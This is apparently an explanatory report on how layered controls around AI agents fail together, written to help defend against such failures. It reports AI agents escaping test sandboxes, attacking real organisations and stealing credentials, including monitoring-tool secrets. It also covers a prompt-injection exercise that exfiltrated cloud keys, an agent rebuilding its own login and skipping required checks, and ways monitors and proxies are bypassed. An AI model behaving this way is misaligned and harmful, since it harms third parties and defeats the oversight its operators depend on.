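The shared account lets the intern write to the folder by asking the agent to do it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The inherited login is more dangerous for containment, because the agent working for the engineer can merge changes to the rules that contain it. A malicious instruction in a bug report could then reach all four layers without anyone stealing a credential. Under the strictest rule, the agent can no longer write to the folder for the intern or the engineer until someone grants them that right.

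Microsoft follows a similar rule for its Azure SRE Agent, which teams share. The agent must never have more authority than the person asking, though its environment may give it less. Before the agent starts to reason, that person's role determines which tools, credentials and stored memories it gets. Memories are restricted by role because a junior user could otherwise teach the agent a habit that it later follows in an administrator's session. This is sensible, but Microsoft has published no measurements of how well it works and says it still finds gaps in its controls.

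Several agents can also share one account, which increases the damage from a leak. Suppose ten agents each need a different database, and each has a 1% chance of leaking its credentials in a year. With separate accounts, the expected number of exposed databases is 0.1 a year. If they share an account that opens all ten, the chance of at least one leak is still about 9.6%, but any leak exposes all ten databases, so the expected number rises to 0.96. Investigators also can't tell from the audit log which agent did what if all ten use the same name. And cancelling the account stops every agent, so staff may hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

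Agents may also acquire credentials that nobody meant them to have. When its temporary GitHub token expired in an early test, Microsoft's agent studied its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Another time, it found a secret in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft points out that staff who replace exposed credentials wouldn't normally look in either place. An intruder could have found the secret by searching the agent's memory, much as the Drift thief searched support records for passwords.

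Neither incident involved an attacker. An agent may be able to reach more than its account's written permissions allow, because it may gain access through any credential it can read or persuade someone to grant. Microsoft's proxy reduces this risk by keeping real credentials out of the sandbox, but the proxy then becomes a shared component that needs strong protection of its own.

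## What happens when the same people set up and check every layer?

A company can give each layer its own repository and credentials but still have one small team set up all the layers. If that team believes something false, the mistake can reach every layer, a problem engineers encountered long before AI agents existed.

### Three engines and two valves

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. About 20 minutes into the flight, the oil pressure in one of its three engines fell, so the captain shut that engine down and turned back. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine, and the other two stopped. The plane glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine. It landed on that engine alone, and nobody was hurt.

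The night before, mechanics had replaced the master chip detector on each of the three engines. This is a magnetic plug in the oil line that collects metal particles, an early sign of damage. Each plug needs seals to keep the oil in. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, reported that the mechanics had installed all three without seals (*Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report*, 1984).

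Two mechanics did the work, and both made the same mistake of not fitting new seals. They had always collected the plugs from the foreman's office with the seals already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stockroom, in packages tagged as ready for service. The work card required new seals, but the mechanics believed that the day shift or a technician fitted them.

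The last step on the card was to turn each engine with its starter and look for leaks, but the card didn't specify how long to turn it. The mechanics turned all three engines for about 10 seconds each and saw no leaks. Eastern's later tests showed that a leak took about 20 seconds to appear.

During the flight, the captain put the chance of all three engines losing their oil at "one in millions", so the crew looked for an electrical fault in the gauges. They were right that one shared cause was more likely than three separate leaks, but that cause was not an electrical fault.

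Eastern's figures show how badly multiplication fails here. The airline estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 of these plugs since October 1981. In that time, the seals had been missing from four engines on four earlier flights, and flight 855 brought the total to seven. If the omissions were independent, all three engines on one plane would lack seals with probability

0.00007³ ≈ 0.0000000000003, or about 1 in 3 trillion.

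It happened once in roughly 33,000 checks of three engines each. We can't estimate a rate from one accident, but it is enough to reject the assumption that the failures were independent.

Eastern had plenty of warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) counts 12 earlier oil-loss incidents in 20 months, involving missing plugs and missing or damaged seals. After the first few, Eastern rewrote the work card. After each of the others, the airline and its government inspector blamed the individual mechanic, who was disciplined or retrained. Looking at the incidents one at a time made it hard for them to see that mechanics across the airline were not following the written procedure.

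At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, people had disabled two safeguards before the accident began. On 28 March 1979, the main pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve blocked each of their two pipes. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights. The operators opened the valves eight minutes into the accident.

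The plant's licence did not allow the reactor to run with both valves closed. Staff had closed them two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps, and they may never have reopened them, although the presidential commission that investigated the accident could not rule out other explanations. The commission also found that the eight minutes had little effect on the outcome. A relief valve that stuck open did far more damage. The closed valves still show how one routine job can disable both halves of a redundant system.

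In both cases the redundant parts were separate and could have worked. They failed together because people applied one belief or one procedure to all of them. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of ordinary slips, but none of the mistakes that come from a belief the reviewer shares. If a fifth of all mistakes are of that kind, the review misses

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, or 28%.

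A second reviewer with the same belief only reduces this to 20.8%. A crude test that catches half of all mistakes, regardless of what anyone believes, would reduce it to 14%. Running the engines for 30 seconds, which Eastern required after the accident, is this kind of test.

### Test machines that were open to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that should have had no connection to the outside world. It had searched its records because OpenAI had just disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in six runs.

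The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it.

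The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents took place in environments built by the same partner, which SecurityWeek identifies as Irregular.

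| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
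| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it decided that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The way out was already open, so none of this required a sophisticated escape. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and nobody at either company noticed the problem until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed either.

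Several safeguards were meant to keep these models off the internet, but they all relied on the belief that the machines were sealed. The network setting was supposed to seal them, and nobody checked it properly before the runs began. The prompt presented the belief to the model as fact. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which it acknowledges is safe only if the environment contains the models. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now admits that a test range can look low-risk because its targets are fictional.

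Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, the way the test environment was set up. By that description, the network setting was a single point of failure. Adding layers is the right remedy for that, but a new layer would have helped only if its designers had not assumed that the machines were sealed. A live monitor built to treat every connection as part of the simulation, for example, could have run through the whole attack without raising an alarm.

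Trying to reach a public website from inside one of the machines would have been more useful than another review of the plans. This test takes seconds, and its result doesn't depend on what either company believes. Waiting for a break-in to reveal the problem was unreliable, since only seven runs led to a known one. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision.

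### When the model and its monitor share the belief

Falsely telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet access may have been worse than telling them nothing, because a model told this has some reason to treat any website it reaches as fake. Anthropic's July report relied on this explanation, saying that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

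Anthropic has since withdrawn that claim, at least in its strong form. It had taken the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. In later experiments, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, although it made the model more willing to mention possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

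The prompt probably mattered more for Opus 4.7. This model identified the company as real, but treated anything it could reach as a target the exercise allowed. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. None of the four prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic now advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody has set up the network wrongly.

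The research model decided to stop, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, which makes that decision less reassuring.

A model's mistaken belief can also spread to the software that checks it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. One type reads a model's reasoning after the run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught two of the incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitor ran separately and worked as designed, but it relied on the model's own account of the situation.

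Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the hacking filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents and tested them on the same kind of behaviour. The filters already existed, but the decision to trust the environment had meant running without them.

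### One contractor, several laboratories

OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's test environments. In one test, a model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for the site. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had encountered the same kind of name match, so the two laboratories may have used the same exercise, though neither has named the site.

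On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model. A letter about the incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the cases at the three laboratories were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients had been affected.

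Two other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a software flaw. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the exercise, but the institute had given them internet access on purpose.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compete with each other and have separate models, staff and security teams, but their test programmes all used the same supplier, Irregular. The three programmes were therefore not independent sources of evidence that such testing is safe. The laboratories also had the same reason to trust Irregular, because each had switched off safeguards for the tests and relied on the company to contain the models.

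Laboratories still have good reasons to share a contractor. Few companies know how to build realistic hacking exercises, and an outside tester has less reason than a laboratory to judge the laboratory's models favourably. Sharing also spreads warnings faster. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related one on 29 July. With three separate contractors, fewer laboratories would probably have had the fault, but one that did might have taken longer to learn of it.

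One repair can also protect every client. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular has disconnected all its tests from the internet and won't reconnect them until it has a new way to contain the models. The laboratories could keep most of these advantages and protect themselves by testing the connection from their own side. Anthropic has accepted part of the responsibility, since it could have checked the environment or read the network logs more thoroughly.

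### The person who approves each action

Many companies also count a human approver as a layer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says they paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. It calls this approval fatigue and noticed it within weeks of the launch.

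The 93% approval rate covers all requests, including harmless ones, so it does not show how often users approve dangerous ones. If only 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic has not published how many dangerous requests users approved, which is needed to measure how much protection their review adds. In its usage data, experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests that some now supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action.

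Fatigue matters for joint failures because it affects every request that the same person sees. Suppose that a reviewer is alert half the time and misses 10% of dangerous requests, and is tired the other half and misses 90%. The average miss rate is 50%. If an attack needs two approvals in one sitting, multiplication predicts that both will get through 25% of the time. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, or 41%.

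Asking the same person to approve an action twice adds much less protection than asking two people who tire at different times. Asking for approval less often may help more. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent work freely in one folder and blocks the network by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. The remaining requests should get more attention, though Anthropic hasn't reported whether they do.

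An approver also can't stop something that happens before they are asked. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer.

An attack may even come through the person who approves the agent's actions. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt looked like an ordinary list of tasks, but it included an instruction for Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times.

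The result applies to one prompt and measures how reliably the agent obeyed, not how many employees would have fallen for the email. But it is strong evidence that several defences had the same weakness. The model's training and the classifiers both depend partly on whether the user wants an action, and here the user appeared to have asked for it. If the agent had asked for permission, it would have asked the employee who had just pasted the instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

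Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings could have worked. A network rule blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer, whoever had asked for it, and a file rule could have kept the agent from reading the credentials. Neither rule depends on anyone's intentions, but both would fail if the prompt also persuaded the employee to turn them off.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

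In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage while Kiro, its AI coding agent, was using one engineer's access. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system, and that it decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region of the world.

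Amazon disputed the newspaper's account in a public statement. It blamed user error, a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon added that Kiro by default asks for permission before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon is probably right that the access settings were the root cause, since an agent without the right to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But the agent mattered too, because it may try deleting a live system to fix a problem, which an engineer with the same access might never think of doing. The permission layer and the human approver also shared a weakness, because the engineer whose role was too broad was also the person who could approve what the agent did with it. According to the Financial Times, such changes normally need a second person's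 approval, but this one did not.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a form of separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it. A second engineer would very likely have questioned a plan to delete a working environment. Peer review is less likely to stop a request that looks routine, like the prompt in Anthropic's exercise, or one based on a belief both engineers share, as with the seals on flight 855.

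## Can shared software and shared machines defeat separate controls?

A company could give every layer its own repository, credentials and staff but still run the layers on the same machines. A fault or an intruder in a shared machine, or in a program that several controls rely on, can affect controls that look separate in the design.

### An agent on the same machine as its controls

Microsoft originally ran its Azure SRE Agent the way many coding assistants run, with the code the model wrote, its tools, its credentials and the harness all on one machine. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop, enforces policy and fetches credentials. This single-machine setup works better when a person watches each step, but the SRE Agent worked largely alone.

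The agent was able to replace its expired GitHub token because it could read the harness's files, including its login source code. Microsoft argues that better checks inside the harness would not have helped, because an agent on the same machine can read, change, stop or bypass them.

In another incident, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, sent the image there and read the reply. The prompt had told it not to do this, but the agent's code used the host's network connection and nothing blocked the request. The screenshot was a test image, but a real one could have put customer data on a third party's server.

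The shared machine connected three layers:

| What the agent shared with the harness | Layer at risk | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Identity | Learn how the harness gets credentials, or read a stored secret |
| Running programs | Permission | Change or stop the program that checks its commands |
| Network connection | Network | Send data anywhere the host could reach |

Reliability engineers would call the coupling factor "same location", as with the cables at Browns Ferry. Microsoft doesn't report all three layers failing at once, so these incidents show a shared weakness but not yet a joint failure. But an agent that did both things in one session could have obtained a credential and sent it to an outside server. Microsoft has since moved the harness out of the agent's reach.

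That move would not have prevented a third incident. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead without the last two checks. If both checks needed the logging service, as seems likely, one outage disabled two safeguards.

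### One kernel under several controls

Containers on one machine share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls every program's access to memory, files and the network. In the running example, the kernel keeps the coding agent inside its container. With most network plugins, it also enforces the egress policies for pods on that machine. An agent that took control of the kernel could therefore leave its container, remove its own network restrictions and read the tokens of every other pod on the machine.

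The API server usually runs elsewhere, so the identity, permission and admission checks would still work at first. How long they lasted would depend on what else was running on the agent's machine. If the deployment program ran there, the agent could use that program's token to rewrite all four layers.

Unless somebody sets a restriction, Kubernetes may put a pod on any machine with enough room. If it chose at random among ten machines, the agent and the deployment program would have a 10% chance of sharing one. An intruder who could wait would need them to share a machine on only one day. If the agent's pod restarted every day on a randomly chosen machine, the probability of that happening within 30 days would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

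A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives the agent less to attack on the host. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. The virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but only two of them work outside its kernel. An agent with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine could get past the other four, so treating all six as independent layers would overstate the protection. Anthropic keeps those four simple because it relies mainly on the outer two.

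The host's kernel can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that could be exploited in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company that runs code for agents. A researcher found it during a hacking contest. A virtual machine could read some of its host's memory, though running code on the host succeeded only in laboratory tests. Blanco (2026) explains in *PwnEscape* that the fault was in the host's network code, not in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The barrier between the virtual machine and its host therefore depended on the network code as well as KVM.

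Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* also describes a firewall at the host's network boundary. The firewall filters connections and name lookups and, like Microsoft's proxy, adds credentials to approved requests. This protects the credentials well from code inside the sandbox, but isolation, network control and identity then all depend on the host. Full control of the host could defeat all three, while reading its memory might expose credentials but would not turn off the firewall. Vercel acknowledges that its isolation holds only if both the virtual machine and the host-side network controls hold.

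### A checker that could read every secret

A control can also endanger the others through the permissions that come with its job. Ingress-nginx is an open-source program that routes outside traffic to programs in a Kubernetes cluster. Its admission webhook tested proposed routing rules before the cluster accepted them. By default, ingress-nginx could also read every Secret in the cluster, where Kubernetes stores passwords, keys and certificates.

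In March 2025, ingress-nginx's developers fixed CVE-2025-1974, a flaw in its webhook with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) warned that the flaw, combined with others announced that day, gave anything on a cluster's internal network a good chance of taking over the whole cluster without credentials. More than 40% of Kubernetes clusters used ingress-nginx.

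Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports in *IngressNightmare* that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable and that more than 6,500 clusters exposed the webhook to the public internet. These figures don't measure how many systems were broken into.

Weaknesses in other layers made the programming error so dangerous. The webhook didn't check who was sending it requests, any pod could normally reach it, and its account could read far more than it needed to test routing rules. Wiz was surprised by how little the design limited the webhook's privileges. In the running example, the default-deny egress policy would have stopped the agent from connecting to the webhook directly. Without that policy, the agent could have used the webhook, which is part of the admission layer, to collect credentials for the rest of the cluster.

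Kubernetes and Wiz both advised administrators who couldn't update immediately to turn off the webhook temporarily. The permanent fix also removed some of the checking. Neither change reduced protection much, because the webhook mainly warned users about mistakes in their own routing rules, but the case shows that adding a check can make a system less safe.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let J be the share of dangerous actions that the existing layers miss, and m the share of those that a new layer also misses. Let r be the share of dangerous actions that succeed because of a flaw in the new layer itself, whatever the other layers do. The joint miss rate with the new layer is then about Jm + r, so the new layer helps only if

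r < J(1 − m).

If the existing layers miss 1 dangerous action in 100 and the new layer misses 1 in 100 of those, r can be almost 1 in 100 before the new layer does more harm than good. If the existing layers miss only 1 in 10,000, that limit drops to about 1 in 10,000. A powerful but poorly protected checker is therefore most likely to do harm in a system that was already well contained.

Wiz expects to find more flaws in other admission webhooks, which often have high privileges and accept requests without authentication. Ingress-nginx was due to be retired in March 2026, after which its developers would no longer fix security flaws.

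### Compromised scanners and gateways

Many companies scan software for known flaws before they allow it to run. The scanner often runs in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes software, and may have access to the pipeline's credentials. In March 2026, intruders exploited such access through Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner from Aqua Security.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), intruders stole a privileged token from the automation of Trivy, a scanner, in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the intruders used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of a companion tool, which runs Trivy on GitHub, to altered code. The altered tool stole credentials and then ran the real scan,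 so users saw the results they expected. The team removed the malicious files within about three hours, but the intruders returned on 22 March and published more.

One victim was the European Commission, which received the malicious scanner through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this led to a breach of the Commission's cloud platform for public websites. The intruder got a key with management rights over other Commission cloud accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder had entered them. The intruder stole 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to the websites of up to 71 clients. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the intruder stole the key.

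Another victim was LiteLLM, a gateway that lets applications use models from many suppliers. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain what they think went wrong. Every step of LiteLLM's build pipeline shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read long-lived credentials for publishing releases that it did not need. The pipeline also did not fix which version of Trivy it used. On 24 March, the intruders published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Both contained code to steal more credentials, including cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens.

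Trivy and LiteLLM come from different suppliers and do different jobs, but a company that used both could have received malicious versions of each within a week, probably through one chain of thefts. In the running example, the danger would be greatest if the pipeline that scanned the agent's image also held the deployment account's credentials. A malicious scanner, though installed to strengthen the admission layer, could steal those credentials and give an intruder control of all four layers.

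Two barriers held. LiteLLM's official container image uses fixed versions of the packages it depends on, so it did not pick up the malicious release. Aqua builds its commercial products in a separate system with its own secrets and signing keys, and reviews changes from the open-source version before adopting them. Aqua found no sign that the intruders had affected those products.

### The same security product on every machine

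A security tool can also cause a joint failure by accident. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs inside the Windows kernel to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to its detection rules crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

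CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule, introduced that February, which was meant to compare 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as the rules accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read the missing input, and because it was running in the kernel, the whole machine crashed.

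Several checks should have caught the mistake, but they had the same blind spot:

- All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the last input.
- The stress test used a rule designed to match any value.
- The program that checked new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.
- The first few rules of this type worked on customers' machines because they, too, accepted any value for the last input.

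Every check was certain to miss this fault, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. CrowdStrike now tests each input with a specific value. It also now releases such rules in stages, which would have limited the damage even if every test had missed the fault. The July rule had no staged release, much like the configuration changes behind the later Google and Cloudflare outages.

A crash like this usually stops an agent along with everything else on its machine. It is more dangerous if it stops the machines running the agent's controls but not the agent's own machine. In the running example, if the image-checking service crashed while the API server kept working, the cluster would admit unapproved images under the sample setting in the Kubernetes documentation, which fails open.

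CrowdStrike has a good reason to run its sensor in the kernel, where it can see and block malware from early in startup. Keeping security software out also has a drawback. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, companies' monitoring software couldn't see inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that these don't replace live monitoring.

### Failures that stayed in one layer

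Some recent sandbox failures were not common-cause failures. Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products have been dependable, but an egress proxy it built itself failed. The established tools include the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines; gVisor, which sits between a container and the host's kernel; and seccomp, which limits what a program can ask the kernel to do.

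Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so the proxy allowed connections to it. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because it checked only whether the destination was on its list.

The hypervisor and the other isolation tools kept working, but they weren't designed to check uploads to an approved service, so the proxy was a single point of failure for this route. Anthropic's fix is another proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't determine where a request came from. This seems sensible, but it puts the new check on the agent's side of the boundary, where an agent with full administrator rights might be able to interfere with it.

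Anthropic concludes that the software a company builds itself is often the weakest layer. This is plausible, since attackers have been testing the established tools for much longer, but the evidence is a few incidents at one company. But even the Linux kernel, one of the most thoroughly tested pieces of software, had the PwnEscape flaw. Established tools probably fail less often, but their failures can affect far more systems and more of the controls on each system.

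Vercel had a similar problem with its network filter. On 13 October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could get data out through an approved server, which would pass it on to an unapproved one. AIR, the security company that discovered the flaw, had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule it out. Vercel did not yet have a fix.

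This flaw and PwnEscape became public within days of each other and affected the same product, but they call for different defences. The filter flaw left the virtual machine intact, so an independent control, such as keeping secrets out of the sandbox, could still limit the loss. But another control on the host would be of little use against an intruder who had taken over that host through its kernel.

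In the two filter failures, Anthropic's proxy and Vercel's filter each approved a destination without controlling what happened to the data once it arrived. Adding a second filter of the same type, even from a different company, would probably have let the same data through, which would be a common-mode failure in the strict sense.

Checks that approve a tool once and don't look at it again can have a similar gap. Docker recently fixed a sandbox flaw that let malicious updates to previously approved agent add-ons send API keys to an attacker, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026). Microsoft found that an outside tool server could expand what it offered its agent after approval, and that the protocol connecting them had no way to detect the change.

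## How did a shared service undo the containment of OpenAI's test agents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet connection, unlike Anthropic's, which had been open to the internet by mistake. The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

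### One approved route

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the intended design. Each training or test run got its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, so an agent that broke out of its container would still face the network restrictions.

Some runs had no internet access, but agents often need to install packages. OpenAI therefore let their containers reach Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory fetched packages from public libraries and kept copies, so the containers never had to contact those libraries directly. Many companies take this sensible precaution. But many runs shared the same Artifactory credential, so it didn't identify the agent making a request.

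The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests either. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox.

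The test also gave agents a reason to look for a way out. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

### The first escape

The problem began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. The shared credential let them write files as well as fetch packages, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

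By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created their own accounts and installed add-ons that ran commands inside the service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

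The run continued for another week, until the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it, staff found the agents' accounts and add-ons. They took the service offline on 5 July and began moving traffic to a rebuilt copy the next day. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The security tests resumed on 7 July.

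Agents had been using Artifactory to reach the internet for almost six weeks, but OpenAI shut it down only after it stopped working. This fits the earlier observation that people notice failures that block requests much sooner than failures that let them through.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The repairs blocked the old method, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same software. Later that day, they started a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders, which didn't require a credential.

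In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Most of these agents were looking for clues on Hugging Face about the scoring, rather than for answers. They had already worked out how to produce the code that proves a task is complete, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

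On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

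Hugging Face's layers also shared parts. An agent used one secret, belonging to a tool that managed access to the company's Kubernetes clusters, to list about 54 connected destinations. Agents also used a stolen credential for the company's private network to get around the network restrictions on its source code. Less than 13 hours after agents first ran code on a single server, they had administrator-level or machine-level access in several clusters.

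Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Administrator access on 19 July

The agents had also kept attacking OpenAI. On 13 July, they exploited another flaw to run code inside Artifactory, stole the key it used to sign tokens and made themselves an administrator token. They left the key material in a part of the service that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and made a new administrator token.

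That day, agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of an Artifactory container onto its host machine. They gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes, and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

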